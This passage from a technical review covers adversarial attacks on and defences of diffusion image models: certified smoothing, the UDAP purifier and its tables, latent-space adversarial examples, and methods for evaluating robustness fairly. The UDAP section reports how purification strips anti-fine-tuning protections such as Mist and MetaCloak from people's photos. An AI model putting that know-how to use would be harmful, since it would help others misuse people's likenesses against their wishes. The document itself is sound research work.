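With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is $0.25\times(1.28+1.28)=0.64$. At exactly that length, the two bounds meet at one half.

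The proof limits the worst-case gain, which neither Smooth Diffusion nor Isometric Diffusion does. $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of change in the image. This smoothness comes from the averaging, so it holds however rough the underlying network is. DiffPure classifies a single draw, so it has no such guarantee. Liu and colleagues point out that the loss for one draw may be steep even if the average over many draws is smooth.

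The guarantee is modest for perturbations spread over a whole picture. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of just under 3/255 to all 3,072 values at once. For a 224-by-224 colour picture, the same radius covers a change of less than half of 1/255 to every value. The probabilities must also be estimated by sampling, so in practice the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

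Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy pictures, which makes $p_A$ low and the radius small. A diffusion denoiser can clean each noisy copy before classification without affecting the proof, because the proof holds for any function applied after the noise. Carlini and colleagues did this in 2022, and Xiao and colleagues developed the idea further in DensePure. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) lists both among four works with proofs for classifiers of this kind. Noise with $\sigma=0.5$ corresponds to $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, or about step 260 of Ho and colleagues' schedule. DiffPure's noise at step 100 corresponds to $\sigma\approx0.17$, so even with averaging and the same probabilities it would guarantee a radius of only 0.22.

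### Purifying pictures before Stable Diffusion learns from them

A purifier for a classifier only has to preserve the label, but one used to prepare protected photographs for fine-tuning Stable Diffusion must also preserve the face and fine detail. Zheng, Xie and colleagues designed UDAP for this purpose in *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* (2026). UDAP relies on DDIM inversion reconstructing protected pictures poorly, and it adds no random noise. In their examples, the average reconstruction distance was 0.004 for clean pictures, 0.034 for those protected with Anti-DreamBooth, 0.056 for Mist and 0.669 for PID, which targets the encoder.

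UDAP encodes the protected picture $x$ as a latent $z$, runs DDIM inversion for 10 of 20 steps, samples back and decodes. It then adjusts $z$ by gradient descent to reduce

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DDIM}}=\big\|\mathcal D\big(\mathrm{sample}(\mathrm{invert}(z))\big)-x\big\|_2^2 .$$

The optimisation stops when the loss falls below 0.004, the average for 1,000 clean ImageNet pictures, or after 100 rounds. The decoded latent is the purified picture. Like CAT, the method needs no clean copy of the picture.

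Zheng and colleagues offer a proof that every successful attack causes a large reconstruction error, but the proof assumes that DDIM inversion is reversible, and an exactly reversible process would reconstruct protected pictures perfectly too. The measured distances are better evidence, although part of PID's large distance probably comes from the autoencoder alone.

They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with DreamBooth on purified photographs and measured how closely the generated faces matched the real person. On CelebA-HQ, models trained on clean photographs scored 0.63.

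| Protection | No purification | DiffPure | GridPure | UDAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Mist | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Anti-Diffusion | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MetaCloak | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

UDAP did best against all five protections, including Anti-Diffusion and MetaCloak, both designed to withstand purification. Recovery from MetaCloak was less complete as measured by FID, which was 265 after UDAP compared with 142 for clean photographs. UDAP had little effect on clean photographs, and it still worked when the protection came from a different version of Stable Diffusion. Purification took about three seconds per picture on eight graphics cards.

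The identity score is sensitive to the stopping threshold. In a test that mixed clean pictures with ones protected by Anti-DreamBooth, raising the threshold from 0.004 to 0.005 reduced the score from 0.63 to 0.28. A set of protected pictures scored higher, at 0.40, with no purification, so either incomplete optimisation does harm or the scores vary a lot between runs.

The main experiments do not test UDAP against an attack designed to defeat it. A protection that kept its reconstruction error below 0.004 would make UDAP stop early, though it might have to disturb the model less. The paper treats the protections as attacks that waste a trainer's computing time, although three of its authors had also worked on Anti-Diffusion, whose stated aim is to prevent abuse of diffusion models.

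### Searching for adversarial images among realistic ones

Purifiers preserve changes that lead from one realistic picture to another, and an attacker can exploit this. The attacker looks for a realistic variation of the picture, with slightly different shapes, colours or textures, that another network misclassifies, rather than adding noise-like perturbations to pixels. Researchers call such pictures *unrestricted adversarial examples* because there is no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) identifies vulnerability to these examples and slowness as the two main weaknesses of existing purifiers.

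Diffusion models help with the search. The attacker inverts a photograph to a noisy latent $z_t$ and looks for a change to it that raises the loss of a classifier $f$ on the finished picture:

$$\max_\delta\ L\big(f(\mathcal D(\mathrm{sample}(z_t+\delta))),\,y\big).$$

Denoising suppresses much of what would make an adversarial image unrealistic, so the changes that survive tend to look natural. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation* that when an attack changes only one latent, its effect on the denoiser's noise estimates grows from step to step and can spoil the image. Their method, HAM, spreads the change over many steps and keeps the latents' statistics close to those of the clean image.

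They computed attacks on one classifier, ResNet-50, and tested them on others, including one protected by DiffPure:

| Attack | What it changes | Success against DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | Pixels | 26.8% |
| TIM | Pixels | 54.3% |
| ACA | One diffusion latent | 69.4% |
| DiffAttack | One diffusion latent | 78.0% |
| HAM | Latents at many steps | 83.9% |
| NCF | Colours | 84.1% |

These success rates count any wrong label, so they include the classifier's ordinary mistakes. In Liu and Wei's ImageNet tests, classifiers mislabelled between a quarter and two fifths of clean pictures after purification, so hardly any of DIM's 26.8% may be due to the attack. The attacks through diffusion latents clearly do better. But NCF, which only alters colours and uses no diffusion model, did as well as HAM, as Nie and colleagues' warning about colour would suggest. To survive purification, a change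 has to fit the purifier's model of realistic images, and searching diffusion latents is one way to find such a change.

It is not known whether smoother latents would make this search easier. Wang and colleagues did not compare models of different smoothness. A smoother model might help the attacker by making inversion more accurate and keeping small changes from growing between steps. But the same change to a latent would also alter the picture less, so the attacker would need larger changes. Wang and colleagues' ablation suggests that smoothness might mainly improve how the adversarial pictures look. Replacing prompt-based guidance with a more stable kind reduced the pictures' FID from 69.7 to 62.9 but did not make them more successful against other classifiers. Running the same attack through Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its Smooth Diffusion version, with equal limits on the visible change,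 would test directly whether smoothness helps.

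## Testing whether a regularised model resists attack

The papers on Smooth Diffusion and Isometric Diffusion do not test the finished models against attacks, so only an experiment can show whether smoothing protects them. The attack has to be strong, because a weak one can make a vulnerable model look robust. DiffPure kept 48.9% accuracy against Liu and colleagues' strongest attack, described earlier. When the attack used a tenth of the steps and only one random draw per gradient, DiffPure appeared to keep 69.0%.

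### The order of a fair test

An evaluation starts by stating what the attacker knows, what the attacker can change, and by how much. A limit of 8/255 per pixel value makes sense for a photograph but not for starting noise. A user who can pick any random seed faces no limit on the noise, so imposing one measures the model's sensitivity rather than a realistic threat. Stable Diffusion's starting noise has 16,384 entries and a length of about 128. A change of length 6.4 is 5% of that, while two independent noise vectors are about 181 apart. The evaluator should rescale the altered vector to its original length, or the attack may succeed merely because the sampler received atypical noise.

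The attacker computes gradients on the finished model with its defence in place. Perturbations made for an older model only test whether existing protections still work. The attack's objective matters as much as the number of steps. In the tests described earlier, AdvDM did more damage in 40 steps at well-chosen noise levels than in 1,000 steps across all noise levels.

If the system draws random noise, the attacker should average gradients over several draws. Averaging 20 draws reduces the random part of the gradient to about 22% of its size in a single draw. The evaluator must then score the perturbation on new draws. Suppose each perturbation works on one draw in ten. An evaluator who tries ten draws per picture and counts the attack as successful if any of them works will report a success rate of about 65%, though an attacker with a single attempt succeeds only 10% of the time.

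Randomness can also raise measured robustness without making the denoiser less sensitive. Liu and colleagues added an extra source of noise to a purifier's sampler, and in preliminary tests the purifier resisted attack better, with slightly lower accuracy on clean images. They suggest studying the protection that comes from randomness separately from the denoiser's own ability to remove perturbations. The two can be separated by running a second attack in which the attacker knows the sampler's random draws.

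The evaluator should keep adding steps and random restarts until the attack's success rate stops rising, since a stronger attack can change how two defences compare. The table shows classifier accuracy under attack for Liu and colleagues' ordinary purifiers and for versions they fine-tuned on adversarial perturbations.

| Data and attack | Ordinary purifier | Fine-tuned purifier | Difference, in points |
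|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 steps, 10 draws | 56.0% | 62.1% | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 200 steps, 20 draws | 48.9% | 55.8% | 6.8 |
| ImageNet, 20 steps, 10 draws | 46.9% | 48.0% | 1.1 |
| ImageNet, 200 steps, 20 draws | 35.3% | 35.8% | 0.5 |

The advantage on CIFAR-10 remained under the stronger attack. On ImageNet it shrank to about five images in 1,024, which is too small a difference to be meaningful.

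The attack used in SRL-VAE's training takes ten steps of 0.02 and limits the perturbation to 8/255, or about 0.031. It can reach that limit in two steps and may then jump back and forth across the allowed region, so smaller steps from several starting points might find perturbations it missed.

The attack should succeed more often as its budget increases, which can be checked by repeating it at several budgets. One of these should be large enough to let the attacker replace the photograph with a different one. If the attack still fails at that budget, the attack itself is broken.

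Every robustness score should be reported with the model's image quality without an attack, because a model can become more robust by producing worse images. A model that always returns the same picture resists every attack, and one that blurs all its pictures gains some resistance.

### When gradients mislead the attacker

*Gradient masking* means that a model's gradients fail to lead an attacker to perturbations that would fool the model, even though they exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced it to three causes: operations without useful derivatives, randomness, and computations so long that gradients vanish or explode. They found that seven of the nine defences they examined from one machine-learning conference relied on these effects, and they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

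Diffusion sampling is random and takes many steps, and a developer can easily add an operation without useful derivatives. Suppose a service rounds every pixel value to the nearest hundredth before editing. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. The model is still as fragile as before, because raising a pixel value by 0.03 still raises the rounded value by 0.03. An attacker can get around the rounding by computing gradients as if it returned its input unchanged.

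Several results should make an evaluator suspect masking:

- A single large gradient step does more damage than many small ones.
- Perturbations computed on another model do more damage than those computed on the model under test.
- Random search finds successful perturbations for pictures on which the gradient attack fails.
- Success stops rising as the budget grows, and stays below 100% even without a limit.

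Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed the second sign in the tests described earlier, where perturbations made with version 1.4 harmed it more than perturbations made with 2.1 itself. Showing none of the four signs is only weak evidence that a model is robust. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences whose developers had already tried to attack them adaptively. They advise designing each attack for the particular defence, because no standard attack works against every defence.

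Gradient masking could also bias the comparison against a model regularised by smoothing. If the original model has a rougher loss, its gradients may be less useful to PGD, and it may look more robust than the smoothed version. To guard against this, the evaluator can attack each model with perturbations computed on all the models in the comparison and record the worst result for each picture.

### What a plot along random directions leaves out

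To illustrate SRL-VAE's smoothness, Lee and colleagues shifted a picture along two random directions and made a surface plot of the squared distance between its new code and its original one. The surface looks smoother for SRL-VAE than for the original encoder, but this is evidence only about typical directions.

To see how much such a plot can miss, take a map on 256-by-256 colour pictures with a gain of 100 in one direction and 1 in every other. A plane through two random directions typically captures a share of only $\sqrt{2/196{,}608}\approx0.0032$ of a step along the sensitive direction. The steepest direction anywhere in the plot therefore has a gain of about

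$$\sqrt{1+(100^2-1)\,\frac{2}{196{,}608}}\approx1.05 .$$

Without the sensitive direction, the gain would be 1 throughout. The two plots would look the same, but an attacker could do 100 times as much damage to one map as to the other.

Lee and colleagues also normalised the plotted values. If they divided each surface by its own maximum, the plot doesn't show overall sensitivity either, because an encoder with ten times the gain in every direction would produce a bowl of the same shape.

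A surface plot is more useful if one of its axes is the direction that an attack found, as in Liu and colleagues' plots of purifiers, but it still covers only that attack. For comparing two models, a curve of success against budget for the strongest of several attacks is better evidence than a surface plot with or without such an axis.

### Deciding what counts as success

An edited picture can change in many ways that nobody minds, so a successful attack is harder to identify than a classifier's mistake. The simplest substitute for a label is the model's own output on the unaltered input, generated with the same random draws. The evaluator uses LPIPS or structural similarity to measure how far the attack moves the output from this reference.

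FID alone can't show whether a model resists attack, because it compares sets of images. If an attack made an image editor shuffle its outputs so that each person in the test set received someone else's portrait, every result would be wrong, but the FID between the outputs with and without the attack would be zero. A paired distance would detect the errors because it compares the two outputs for each person.

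Some tasks have more specific measures, such as the identity score that Peng and colleagues used to check whether a fine-tuned model still draws the right person. For edits that follow a prompt, the evaluator can check that the requested change appeared and that the rest of the photograph was preserved. The network that scores the result should differ from the one whose gradients the attacker used, because otherwise the attack may distort the score without spoiling the picture. People should also look at a random sample of the attacks scored as successful.

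A success rate also needs a threshold. Lee and colleagues set theirs for the Nightshade tests by inspecting pictures, which is reasonable if the choice comes before the comparison. Another method needs less judgement: perturb a separate set of pictures with random noise of the permitted size, and set the threshold at the distance that only 5% of the outputs exceed. The threshold then has a fixed meaning, because an attack succeeds only if it moves the output by a distance that random noise rarely reaches.

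A smoothed model could still appear more robust than it is if its pictures are less varied, because all distances between its outputs would then be shorter. For each model, the evaluator should also report the typical distance between two pictures made from the same prompt with different seeds. If the smoothed model's attack distances and seed-to-seed distances are both 20% shorter than the unsmoothed model's, smoothing has probably reduced variety without improving robustness.

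### What the existing papers tested

The table applies these checks to the six methods for regularising or hardening a model. "Own attack" means the researchers computed the perturbations on the finished model.

| Method | Attack tested | Own attack | Attack strength varied | Clean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth Diffusion | None | No | No | Yes |
| Isometric Diffusion | None | No | No | Yes |
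| SRL-VAE | PhotoGuard, Mist, Glaze and Nightshade | Not reported | For Nightshade only | Yes |
| CAT | Nine protections | No | No | No |
| Briglia and colleagues' training | Changes to the noisy image during sampling | Yes | Yes: one step or PGD, in 25% to 100% of sampling steps | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues' training | None in the main experiments | No | No | Yes |

SRL-VAE's editing results also cover only one editing strength, 0.5, which Lee and colleagues chose as a compromise after noticing that stronger edits weaken the perturbations. They took only the encoder attack from PhotoGuard because they considered the attack on the whole editor too specific to one inpainting model. An attack on the complete editor with SRL-VAE installed would fill both gaps.

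Peng and colleagues present CAT as an adaptive attack on protective perturbations, and it does respond to that defence. However, the same experiment is not an adaptive test of the adapted autoencoder as a defence.

*Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?* (Briglia, Mirza and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of their earlier preprint, proposes adversarial training for models that must cope with noisy or corrupted data, and lists resilience to iterative adversarial attacks among the method's advantages. Theirs is the only row with a reported attack computed on the finished model, though that attack isn't delivered through a photograph.

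The fine-tuned purifiers of Liu and colleagues went through a more complete evaluation than any of the six. The evaluation included attacks on the finished purifier, averaged gradients, more steps, known random draws, two measures of perturbation size, and accuracy on clean images. It was easier to design because a classifier supplied the labels.

### A controlled test of latent smoothing

The direct test compares three models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, the same model with Guo and colleagues' smoothing LoRA, and the same model with a control LoRA trained without the smoothing loss ($\lambda=0$). The original tests lacked this control. It should use the same pictures and training settings as the smoothing LoRA, ideally with the pictures, time steps and noise draws in the same order.

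The evaluator attacks each model in three places:

- **Starting noise.** The attacker changes the noise by up to 5% of its length to move the finished picture as far as possible. The sampler is deterministic, so there are no later draws to average over.
- **Inverted photograph.** The attacker changes the photograph's latent code before DDIM inversion. The editor then samples from the recovered noise with a new prompt. Entering after the encoder prevents the encoder from amplifying the change.
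- **Encoder.** The attacker changes the pixels by up to 8/255, and the editor adds noise and denoises in the usual way. All three models have the same encoder, so a perturbation aimed only at the code works for all of them. A second attack, through the whole editor, needs separate perturbations for each model.

All three tests should use the same prompts, photographs and noise for every model, as Guo and colleagues did when measuring ISTD. Random changes of the same size provide a baseline in each test.

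Different explanations of the effect of smoothing predict different results. The table gives the predicted success of attacks on the smoothed model, relative to the control.

| Hypothesis | Starting noise | Inverted photograph | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing lowers only the average gain | Same | Same | Same |
| Smoothing lowers the largest gains and the smallest ones too | Lower | Recovered noise moves further | Same |
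| Smoothing lowers the largest gains and raises the smallest | Lower | Lower | Same |
| Smoothing makes the whole system robust | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Further training explains any benefit | Same, but both differ from the original | Same, but both may differ from the original | Same |

Under the first hypothesis, the smoothed model would still respond less to *random* changes in the noise, so the random baseline distinguishes this hypothesis from the last. The second and third hypotheses differ because the sampler's inverse is most sensitive where the sampler responds least. The evaluator should record the change in both the recovered noise and the edited picture, since sampling can shrink an error that inversion enlarged.

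The third hypothesis describes the best result we could reasonably expect from the smoothing loss. The loss does not act on the encoder, so a large drop in the encoder column would be surprising. Before accepting such a drop, the evaluator should check whether perturbations computed on the control model also fail against the smoothed model. If they succeed where the smoothed model's own perturbations fail, the smoothed model's gradients are masking its weakness.

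### How many pictures the test needs

Suppose attacks succeed on 60% of pictures with the control model and 50% with the smoothed one, and each model faces 500 pictures. Treating the two sets of results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{500}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{500}}\approx0.031 ,$$

so the 10-point difference is about 3.2 standard errors. An experiment of this size would detect a true difference of 10 points about 89% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 pictures, the number in SRL-VAE's editing test, the difference would be only 1.4 standard errors and the chance of detecting it about 30%. Halving the difference to 5 points requires about 2,000 pictures for the same precision.

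Using the same pictures for both models makes the comparison sharper. If attacks succeed on 15% of pictures only with the control and on 5% only with the smoothed model, the difference is still 10 points, but the standard error falls to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15+0.05-0.10^2}{500}}\approx0.019 ,$$

and the difference is now about 5.1 standard errors. Testing three entry points gives chance three opportunities to produce a false result. Requiring a difference of 2.4 standard errors in each test, instead of 1.96, keeps the overall risk near 5%.

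Using more pictures doesn't reduce variation between training runs. When Peng and colleagues changed the rank of CAT's adapters from 4 to 128, the identity scores varied between 0.489 and 0.544 without a steady trend. Some of that variation probably comes from randomness in training. The experiment should therefore include at least three smoothing LoRAs and three controls, trained from different random seeds, and compare the variation within each type with the difference between the two types.

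Xue and colleagues measured 65 seconds per picture for 100 steps of AdvDM, so one pass over 500 pictures would take about nine hours. An attack through all 50 sampling steps would be much slower. The evaluator could first run a pilot on 50 pictures to find out how many attack steps and restarts are enough before attacking the full set.
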